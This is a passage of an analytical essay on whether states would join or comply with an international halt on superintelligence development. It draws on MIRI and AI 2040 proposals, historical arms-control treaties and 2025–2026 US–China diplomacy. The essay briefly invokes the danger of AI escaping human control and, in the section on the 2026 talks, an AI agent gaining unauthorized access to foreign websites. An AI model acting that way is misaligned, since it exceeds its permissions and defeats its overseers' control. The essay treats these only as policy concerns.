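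MIRI wants the rest of the world to join eventually. It estimates that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. But it thinks a determined coalition led by the two countries could bring in other potential developers or suppress their work. Most countries have few advanced chips and no way to make more. If the coalition controlled the supply, outsiders' chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete, so a country without many chips could stay out and do little harm. Under the withdrawal rules in Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It*, the coalition could still take protective actions against a former member if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

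This argument works only if the states with the most chips join the coalition. If the United States stays out, a country with most of the computing power would be outside the coalition and could cause problems for its members. Even if both superpowers join, better algorithms would reduce the number of chips an outsider needed, which is one reason MIRI also wants to restrict research.

MIRI's plan depends on the danger of losing control of AI mainly because it needs the support of the United States, which leads in AI. MIRI's *Summary* says the agreement's main purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction. The full proposal adds that people who don't worry about misaligned AI might support a halt for other reasons, such as preventing wars or mass unemployment. China and most middle powers could also support it out of fear of American dominance. But the proposal lists giving up America's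 technological lead among its drawbacks, and a US government that didn't fear losing control of AI would need some other reason to accept that.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, welcomed the Soviet Union as an ally against Germany. *The Coalition* argues that the United States and China could likewise unite against superintelligence as a common enemy that could destroy them both. If superintelligence reliably obeys whoever builds it, the two countries have no common enemy and the comparison fails.

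The examples may fit a coalition against the leader better than the one MIRI has in mind. In nearly all of them, rivals united against a powerful state and made enormous sacrifices to avoid defeat. MIRI notes that US spending on the Second World War peaked at more than 40 percent of annual output. Fear of domination can therefore overcome free riding. But many of these allies were already under attack. The Soviet Union, for example, cooperated with Nazi Germany until Germany invaded it. A restraint coalition would have to form while the leader was still selling its members useful software and, in many cases, protecting them.

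### What Plan A offers other countries

Plan A, the proposal that Gan used as a test case, comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They would declare where their chips are, open their AI research to each other and raise the permitted level of AI together. The plan would slow the race and spread its results more widely, but it wouldn't permanently prevent superintelligence from being built.

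Fear of dominance is an important part of China's motive in the scenario. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would favor it. The United States needs other reasons, mainly the risk of losing control of AI and the danger that a few people at home will gain too much power. The scenario simply assumes that the US government chooses wisely.

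Other countries join later. Alexander describes them as observers with almost no vote, who follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it produces. He adds that their participation isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), however, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants the agreement to grow to cover every country with a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain. He expects open research to let other countries catch up.

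Most states would do better to accept this offer than to refuse it, because they would pay little and the two superpowers would go ahead without them anyway. But the offer gives them hardly any control over what happens next. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of the plan, says that one dispute in the scenario is settled by a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout". It argues that democracies other than the United States would probably have little say, because China would object to the possibility of being outvoted.

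Canada and Mongolia might have little say in how Plan A treats them. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China builds data centers in Canada and the United States builds them in Mongolia, so that neither superpower can keep its new computing power if the deal collapses. Each could then quickly seize the other's chips, so the owner would destroy them first. The hosts would get money, jobs and a share of the AI economy, but a breakdown of the deal would turn into a military confrontation on their territory. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to this. Mowshowitz doesn't see it as an especially hard part of the plan, as long as the money is good enough.

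In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan underestimates these countries. He thinks Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU all have leverage and would bargain over their sovereignty, security guarantees and access to technology. He also thinks the concessions most likely to attract China, such as American research and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make Washington refuse. The chip suppliers could probably use their leverage to get much better terms than the scenario gives them, but countries such as Brazil or Nigeria have less to bargain with because they supply nothing that the superpowers urgently need for AI.

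For those countries, the value of joining depends almost entirely on the promised share of the wealth. Plan A would let economies double in size every year. After ten years at that rate, an economy would be about a thousand times larger, while one that grew by 10 percent a year would be only 2.6 times larger. A country that joined as an observer and never got its share would have avoided domination by one superpower, but its economy would still be tiny compared with those of two superpowers.

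## How states facing a stronger rival have responded to arms limits

In the models above, a state that fears a stronger rival usually gains more from a halt than the rival does, so it should be more eager to accept limits. Three historical cases offer a rough test of this. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep a smaller navy than the United States or Britain. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. From 1968 most countries without nuclear weapons promised never to build them, but India refused.

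### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how a group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed giving up this monopoly. An international authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed.

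President Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch made the plan tougher. In his June speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the system of control was working. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it.

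Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Each country had proposed the order of steps that suited it. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs and could withdraw. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game. The Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and it would have to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The United States also felt weaker in one important way, despite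 its monopoly on the bomb. Its forces were shrinking quickly, and Washington thought Soviet troops threatened Europe, according to a history published by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy.

An invented example shows how much the sequence matters to a country that could build its own bomb. Suppose the country values a completed plan at 60, a world in which both sides have bombs at 50, and a lasting American monopoly at 0. If it is sure it can build a bomb, it should give up its program only if it thinks the United States is more than 83 percent likely to disarm at the end. If its program has a 25 percent chance of success, that threshold falls to about 21 percent.

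The veto caused more argument than it probably deserved. Baruch argued against it, saying that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. Moscow saw the veto as protection against a Security Council dominated by the United States and its allies. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann called the issue meaningless because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. They were right about enforcement, but a vote Moscow couldn't block would still have made it easier for the United States to present such a war as lawful.

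According to the United Nations yearbook chapter *The Security Council*, a committee of scientists from the countries on the commission agreed unanimously in September that they had found no scientific reason to think effective control was impossible. The Soviet Union also softened its position slightly. In July Gromyko had said the importance of inspections was greatly exaggerated, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspections within the Security Council system. The United States considered no concessions on its basic plan, and Time reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American inflexibility.

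At the end of December, ten of the commission's members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Did fear of dominance cause the Soviet refusal?

Stalin had good reason to fear the American nuclear monopoly. The historian David Holloway, in *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, says that Soviet leaders basically saw the bombing as directed against them. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of a book by Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb against Russia. Several American generals did favor using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring Moscow to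 accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants destroyed.

The same fear made the plan itself look dangerous. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected the United States to control any international authority in practice. Inspectors could also have found targets for an attack, an example of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

However, other evidence suggests that Stalin would have refused even if he had been less afraid. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing partly on Craig and Radchenko, report that he didn't seem to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. He thought he could catch up or make do with larger conventional forces, and he opposed letting in foreign inspectors. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway finds that Stalin followed the negotiations closely, but warns that this doesn't mean he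 thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

Historians also disagree about who was to blame. Some think Baruch designed his plan as propaganda, while others think he wanted to protect the United States if the deal failed. Times Higher Education's review of Craig and Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* says the plan was bound to fail, partly because news of Soviet spying had made it politically suicidal for Truman to trust Moscow. But it also says that while Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, had thought seriously about how to reach an agreement, nobody in Moscow had. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each sufficient for failure, and that better diplomacy probably wouldn't have changed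 the result.

Fear of American dominance was probably one of Stalin's reasons for refusing, but so was his confidence that he could end the American monopoly himself. According to another Wilson Center article, he told the scientist in charge of the Soviet program in January 1946 to build a bomb quickly, however crude, using what Soviet spies had learned. Stalin was right about his chances, and two senior American science officials had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to do it so soon. Many American officials agreed with Groves, which made them less interested in a deal too.

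The Soviet Union could also tolerate being behind for a while, because four years of nuclear monopoly didn't give the United States anything like dominance. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Europe in a war. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, expected the bomb to help him in negotiations with Moscow but found that it didn't.

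### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

Japan faced a rival it had almost no chance of overtaking. After the First World War it was racing the United States and Britain to build battleships, and was spending about a third of its government budget on the navy. At a conference in Washington in 1921, the United States proposed that the three countries stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and keep their fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. The final treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000.

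Japan's naval planners wanted 70 percent of American strength rather than 60, according to *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest. They believed an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender's. If Japan had 70 percent, the whole American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's and an attack should fail, but at 60 percent it would be 1.67 times as strong.

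Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, the navy minister and head of the delegation, accepted 60 percent. According to JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, a history from Japan's archives, he was thinking of the cost of an arms race and of good relations with the United States. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he also saw that the Americans would have to cut their own fleet and so would threaten Japan less. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, agreed. The reference article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes his judgment that Japan lacked the power to race America, and that the treaty existed "to restrict the other parties".

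Kato had argued against the lower ratio, and in return for accepting it he asked for a limit on Pacific bases. In Article XIX, reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, the three countries agreed to leave fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific as they were. The United States couldn't strengthen its bases in Guam or the Philippines, and Britain couldn't strengthen Hong Kong, although Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. Japan accepted the same rule for Taiwan and many of its smaller islands. The limits made it much harder for the United States to use its larger navy, because an American fleet would have to cross thousands of miles of ocean to fight near Japan, without a strong base there for fuel and repairs. According to a history on the website Weapons and Warfare, Article XIX made Japan the dominant military power in the region.

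American codebreakers were secretly reading the Japanese delegation's cables, so the US negotiators knew that Tokyo would accept a 60 percent ratio if it had to. Japan might otherwise have got a better ratio. It signed because even 60 percent was better than what it could expect from an arms race.

Many Japanese resented the treaty from the start. Viscount Takaaki Kato, an opposition leader, said that the United States had no need to insist on a ten-to-six ratio unless it intended aggression, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Washington Conference*. *Japan Resents the Washington Setback* (1922), a commentary, complained about a second agreement that replaced Japan's alliance with Britain, and predicted that the United States would get its way in any future dispute. Historians disagree about how early the navy turned against the limits. Kanji Kato, the delegation's naval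 adviser, has a reputation as a fierce opponent, but he praised the conference when he got home and may have changed his mind only later.

By the 1930s the opponents were in control. Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships and caused an uproar in the Japanese navy. Japan seized Manchuria the next year, and in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded equality with the United States and Britain in new negotiations, didn't get it, and was free of all limits by the end of 1936.

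Japan left the naval treaty even though it still couldn't outbuild the United States. Its government had become more nationalistic and wanted an empire in China, which Washington opposed. The treaty may also have seemed less useful because for years Congress hadn't paid for all the ships the treaty allowed. When the United States started building again, it outbuilt Japan, as Yamamoto had feared. In 1941 Japan's fleet was about 70 percent as strong as the American one, but its planners expected that figure to fall to about 30 percent by 1944, which gave them a reason to fight soon.

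A weaker state can gain from an arms agreement for more than a decade and still leave it. Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 partly because it feared being outbuilt, but a later government with different ambitions accepted that risk and withdrew.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let countries keep their nuclear weapons if they had exploded one before 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other member promises never to get nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check its civilian nuclear industry. In return, it has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. A member can leave with three months' notice.

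Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most had no prospect of building a bomb soon and gave up little, but West Germany, Japan, Sweden, Canada and Italy could probably have built one. These five had several reasons to sign, few of which had much to do with holding back a superpower.

Some governments mainly feared their neighbors. If a country expects its rival to respond to its bomb by building one too, both may be safer with none. Argentina and Brazil stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than two decades while each watched the other's nuclear program. They joined in the 1990s, after setting up a system to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

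West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, which made nuclear weapons of their own less necessary, but neither was eager to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975, while Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976. Both wanted assurance that inspections wouldn't hurt their nuclear industries, and Japan also had a nuclear-armed neighbor in China.

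Access to civilian nuclear technology was at first a weaker motive for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because suppliers also sold to countries outside it. Canada and the United States had helped India, which never joined the treaty, build a research reactor. Access mattered more after India used plutonium from that reactor in a 1974 nuclear test and suppliers tightened their rules.

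The superpowers also applied pressure. The Soviet Union could expect its Eastern European allies to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1970s the United States discovered that South Korea was trying to develop a bomb, and threatened the relationship on which South Korea's defense depended. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975. It is hard to say how much each motive counted, because countries often had several. South Korea had a dangerous neighbor, an American security guarantee and plans for nuclear power stations, and it was also under American pressure.

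None of these states stopped a superpower from getting further ahead, and the combined American and Soviet arsenal kept growing until the 1980s. The treaty is therefore evidence that states will accept a permanent disadvantage if someone protects them, but weak evidence that they will work together to restrain the strongest.

### Why India refused

India had asked for a treaty that would also require the nuclear powers to stop making weapons and start reducing their stocks. It called the final text discriminatory because only countries without nuclear weapons took on firm new obligations.

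India also had a strong rival in China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic program, claimed that month that India could build a bomb within 18 months. This was optimistic, but India had a reactor and a new plant for extracting plutonium, so it had a realistic chance of catching up with China, though not with the superpowers.

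In 1967, before it refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, India sent an envoy, L.K. Jha, to ask the superpowers for a guarantee against nuclear attack. The following year, they offered members of the treaty a promise to act through the Security Council, where any permanent member could block action. India, then a member of the Council, abstained in the vote on this promise.

Scholars disagree about how much fear of China drove India's nuclear program. India first tested a device ten years after China did, then waited another 24 years to test again and declare itself a nuclear power. That is slower than one might expect if fear of China had been decisive. George Perkovich, who wrote a history of the Indian program, gives more weight to its scientists' ambitions and to national pride, including a former colony's dislike of unequal rules. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, suggests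 that Indira Gandhi's troubles at home help explain the 1974 test. Others reply that India was still responding to a real threat, even if slowly. India's objection to unequal rules was probably sincere, but it was also convenient because it let India keep its options open without saying that it wanted a bomb.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Pakistan wouldn't sign unless India did. Pakistan tested its own nuclear weapons in 1998. Suppliers restricted nuclear trade with India for decades but exempted it in 2008, with strong American support, showing that a state that was important enough could stay outside the treaty and wait for the penalty to end.

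### What separated acceptance from refusal

| | Chance of catching up | Position if it stayed behind | What the stronger side offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union, 1946** | Good | Exposed to American bombs but protected by a large army | Disarmament after controls were working | Refused |
| **Japan, 1922** | Very poor | Outbuilt at sea | Immediate limits on ships and bases | Accepted, then withdrew |
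| **West Germany and Japan, from 1968** | Fairly good | Under American protection | Protection, trade and a vague promise to disarm | Accepted |
| **India, 1968** | Good against China | No reliable protector | Trade and a vague promise to disarm | Refused |

States with a good chance of catching up could refuse limits, but not all of them did. The Soviet Union and India refused because they could build nuclear weapons and didn't trust anyone else to protect them. West Germany also had a good chance of catching up, but it had an ally it more or less trusted and accepted limits. Japan accepted naval limits in 1922, when it couldn't win the race and the United States offered to stop building immediately.

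Timing may have mattered as much as the size of the concession. The Washington Naval Treaty required the American, British and Japanese navies to scrap ships on the same timetable, and battleships were hard to hide. The Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union, the weaker side, to accept controls first and would have let the United States keep its bombs through the early stages. A halt on superintelligence would resemble the naval treaty if the leader stopped its largest training runs on the same day as everyone else. But the leader would still have its chips, so other states would have reasons for suspicion similar to the Soviet Union's.

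The stronger side also accepted limits on itself only under unusual conditions. In 1921 Congress was reluctant to pay for the battleships the navy wanted, so the United States gave up ships it might never have finished. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the treaty text, lists reducing "the burdens of competition in armament" among its aims. In 1946 the United States was confident of its lead and wanted nearly all the controls in place before it disarmed. In 1968 the superpowers wrote rules that mostly applied to other states. American AI companies expect to profit from their spending, so a leader in AI may have less reason to welcome a pause than the United States had in 1921.

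Three cases can't prove a general rule, especially since the same country was the leader, or one of the leaders, in all of them. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the Baruch Plan is a single observation that could have gone differently. They also list several differences between AI and atomic energy: private companies develop AI, the economy already depends on it, and training runs are harder for other countries to detect than nuclear tests. Nobody has yet seen what a superintelligence can do, whereas the effects of an atomic bomb on a city were widely known by 1946.

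The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence is what the winner gets. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little security once a country can be sure of striking back, and they see no similar plateau for AI. The Soviet Union was four years behind and still built a deterrent. If a lead in superintelligence quickly became dominance, a state four years behind might never be able to catch up. A halt would therefore be more valuable to a state that, like Japan, had no hope of winning. A state that thought it could catch up, as the Soviet Union did under Stalin, might see even more reason to keep a secret program going.

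## China, Russia, India and the United Kingdom

China, Russia, India and the United Kingdom all trail the United States in AI. In the race model, each should prefer a halt to an American victory unless it expects the winner to treat it well. None has made a halt its policy or said how it would respond if others proposed one. What they said and did in 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of whether they would join a restraint agreement, comply with it, and accept losses to make the United States comply, but the verdicts on each state are inferences.

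### Why China suspects a trap

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2023 that their governments should talk about the dangers of AI, and officials met in Switzerland the following year. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Americans wanted to discuss AI running out of control. The Chinese delegates dismissed this as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, which Beijing sees as another attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper in May 2026 that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

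This is puzzling at first, because in the race model the near rival gains 35 points from a halt while the leader loses 10. Part of the explanation is that the American limits China knows best, export controls, apply only to China. They reduce the number of advanced chips Chinese companies can buy and leave American companies free to buy more.

Chinese officials may also doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance. Sullivan thinks they consider artificial general intelligence less important than Americans do. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, says the Chinese see several AI races instead of one, and concentrate on spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy. A government that thinks this way would lose little from a halt, since it could keep its factory robots. But it would also see little to gain,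 and might refuse just to keep inspectors out.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Swiss talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in superintelligence as it claims. He says the heads of its top AI labs have complained openly about their lack of computing power, and some have said they may never catch their American competitors. If he is right, an agreement is more likely, because a government that takes superintelligence seriously and expects to lose the race has a strong reason to stop the race, though it would also be more tempted to cheat. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says some Americans already wonder whether China's interest in AI applications is a cover for a hidden program.

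China may also worry that limits would keep it permanently behind. National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges* makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. China has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, so it has much less incentive than they do to accept restrictions. Limits on AI could be fairer if every country agreed to stop at the level of today's best American models, because Chinese companies could spend several months catching up. China would find it much harder to accept a freeze on each country's stock of chips.

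### The US-China talks of 2026

The Trump administration at first took little interest in talking to China about AI. That changed in the spring, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that it alarmed both governments. In July Xi said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control", but he also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". Catherine Thorbecke, who quotes him in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, adds that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China.

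The two governments held a first AI dialogue in September, and Xi then visited Trump in Washington. They agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but only because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, expects one to be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in the other country. The channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it wouldn't slow anyone's progress towards superintelligence.

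Trump said of China's interest in limits, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year or more and refused to slow down. Chinese officials suspect that American proposals would keep China behind, while Trump suspects that Chinese proposals would help it catch up. Both suspicions make sense if each side cares mainly about its share of power, and in that case no agreement can satisfy them both.

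Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the main result, an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government included this in a written statement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, and neither has explained how anyone would check it. Xi again called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

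Officials scheduled the next formal US-China AI dialogue for November 27, with Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Earlier that month, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said he wanted the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. These measures would leave both countries free to build superintelligence.

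Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the AI talks are part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Thorbecke thinks this is a mistake, because governments shouldn't trade tariffs or chips for promises about dangers they share. Her advice is sensible if both sides fear losing control of AI, since each then gains from the other's caution. If fear of dominance is the only motive, the United States loses by accepting a halt, and China would have to offer it something in return. Trade talks would be a natural place to do that.

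### China's alternative forum

China also wants a say in who writes the rules for AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. China says it would coordinate rules on AI and help poorer countries benefit from the technology.

Li's warning is close to a fear of dominance, but his remedy is to share AI more widely. That might suit a country worried about high prices or losing access to foreign models, but it would do little to stop the United States from building superintelligence first. The organization could one day help run a restraint agreement. Some governments might trust it more than a body based in Washington, though the United States, the country that most needs to be restrained, probably wouldn't.

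### Could China still win?

Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Most measurements of today's models support him, showing a smaller gap than Trump claims.

China is much further behind in computing power and money. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion when the leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market were worth about $20 billion each. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably "many years behind". Chinese companies have kept up partly by learning from American models, but that is a poor way to overtake them.

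A government can expect to catch up without expecting to win. Chinese leaders show little sign of expecting to win, and if their chance is 25 percent, as in the race model, they should refuse a halt only if they expect to be treated fairly well after losing. McGuire's point is therefore a serious obstacle mainly if Chinese leaders aren't very afraid of losing. They may not be, since Chinese officials seem to have doubts about superintelligence.

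American reassurance could therefore weaken China's interest in a halt. On December 1, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was not seeking "the strangulation of China" or regime change, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But he also insisted on a favorable balance of power in the region, and he was describing current policy. A later administration with superintelligence might want something different.

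### What chip controls change

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on advanced chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese companies can rent computing power they aren't allowed to buy. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 chips under license, but Bessent says it has ordered few because it is trying to build its own.

Suppose controls like these cut China's chance of winning from 25 to 10 percent, so that a race is worth 10 to it instead of 25. Suppose joining a halt is worth 60 to China if the United States keeps its word, and 0 if the United States secretly builds superintelligence. China should then join if it thinks the United States is at least 17 percent likely to keep its word, compared with at least 42 percent without the controls.

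Chip controls therefore make China less demanding, but they also damage its trust in the United States. If the controls cut that trust from 50 to 15 percent, China would go from joining to refusing. Nobody can measure this effect, though the Chinese reaction suggests that it is real. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A government would understandably doubt that a country that had just cut off its computing power wanted a fair agreement on AI.

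The controls also affect compliance. If China had only a 10 percent chance of winning, it would expect less from a race that resumed after it was caught cheating, so the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 53 to 44 percent in the earlier model. But the controls could also make cheating harder to detect, because the more chips China makes for itself, the more an agreement would depend on inspectors getting into Chinese factories.

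### What China would probably do

China would probably join a halt that visibly stopped the largest American projects and relaxed the chip controls, but refuse one that left the controls in place and froze the American advantage in computing power. This is a guess, because the Chinese government has never publicly discussed such an offer. It also assumes that Chinese leaders come to take superintelligence more seriously than they seemed to in 2024.

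China would be unlikely to comply with limits on superintelligence without inspections. It is the only state outside the United States that could hope to win the race by cheating, and a stronger belief in superintelligence would make it more tempted to cheat as well as more afraid of American dominance.

China could also put more pressure on the United States than any other state could, because American industry needs its rare earths and other minerals. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension was due to expire in late November. China's commerce ministry had also threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules. So far Beijing has used this leverage to get better access to chips. More chips would improve China's chance of winning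 and make a halt less attractive to it, so it seems unlikely to use much of its leverage to restrain the United States unless it gives up hope of catching up.

### Russia

Russia has almost no chance of winning the race. Its companies build their own language models, but sanctions limit their access to Western chips. At the November summit, Vladimir Putin offered Russia as a digital partner to Asian countries and emphasized technological sovereignty. Key4biz's *Trump*, an Italian report on the summit, says that Russia lacks the industrial capacity of the United States and China, and that working with Beijing could make it more dependent on Chinese technology.

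Putin has talked about AI and dominance for longer than most leaders. In 2017 he told students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world", and added that nobody should have a monopoly. In 2023 he called a Western monopoly in AI unacceptable and dangerous. In November 2025 he said Russia couldn't allow itself to depend critically on foreign systems. Each time he proposed developing Russian AI or sharing it with friendly countries, and didn't ask anyone to stop developing AI.

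How much Russia would gain from a halt depends mainly on whether it trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it. Suppose Russia has a 1 percent chance of winning the race to superintelligence, and values winning at 100 and a halt at 60. If it believes its weapons would still deter an attack after it lost, and so values losing at 50, it gains only about 10 from a halt. If it believes superintelligence could disarm it, and so values losing at −100, it gains 158.

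Russia has worried for decades about losing its nuclear deterrent, usually because of missile defense. In 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal from a treaty limiting such defenses. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly condemned Golden Dome, Trump's plan for a missile shield, as deeply destabilizing. A government this worried about interceptors should also fear an AI that could find its submarines or disable its command systems. But Russia has usually responded to missile defenses by building weapons that can get past them, and it may think this would work against superintelligence too.

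Russia's record on international limits is mixed. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits in New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between Russia and the United States, for a year after it expired, if the United States did the same. The treaty ended in February 2026 without a replacement. But in 2023 Russia was one of only four countries that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which did little more than ask the secretary-general for a report. Russia seems more willing to accept limits when it is roughly equal to the United States and can count what both sides have, and neither is true of AI.

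Putin had a chance to raise the subject in Shenzhen in November, at the first meeting of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders. Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani (2026), in *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin*, report that the joint declaration covered UN reform, oil supplies, nuclear risks and the immunity of state officials. Their account of the declaration doesn't mention AI.

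Russia would probably sign a halt that also bound the United States, since it would give up almost nothing, but it might demand relief from sanctions first. It would have little reason to build superintelligence in secret. The larger danger is that it might hide chips or researchers for China in return for money or technology. It could put little economic pressure on the United States to comply, because the two countries trade little. It could contribute threats of sabotage, which other members might not want, and it could use its veto in the UN Security Council to block any enforcement it disliked.

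### India

India can't expect to win either. Its government's AI program has a five-year budget of a little over $1 billion, and by late 2025 it offered researchers and companies subsidized access to about 38,000 AI chips, a tiny fraction of the world's total. India has more to offer as a market, a source of engineers and a site for data centers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each announced investments of more than $10 billion there in late 2025.

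India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that focused mostly on access. Prime Minister Narendra Modi listed national sovereignty among his principles for AI, alongside accountability and inclusion. About 90 countries and organizations, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, endorsed the summit's nonbinding declaration. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. India joined the American-led Pax Silica the same week.

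These choices suggest that India is more afraid of being left out than of being dominated by the United States. India also has to consider the possibility of a Chinese victory. Suppose it values an American victory at 50 and a Chinese victory at 0. If the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning, the race has an expected value of 36 for India, compared with 60 for a halt. India would benefit considerably from an agreement, partly because it would rule out a Chinese victory.

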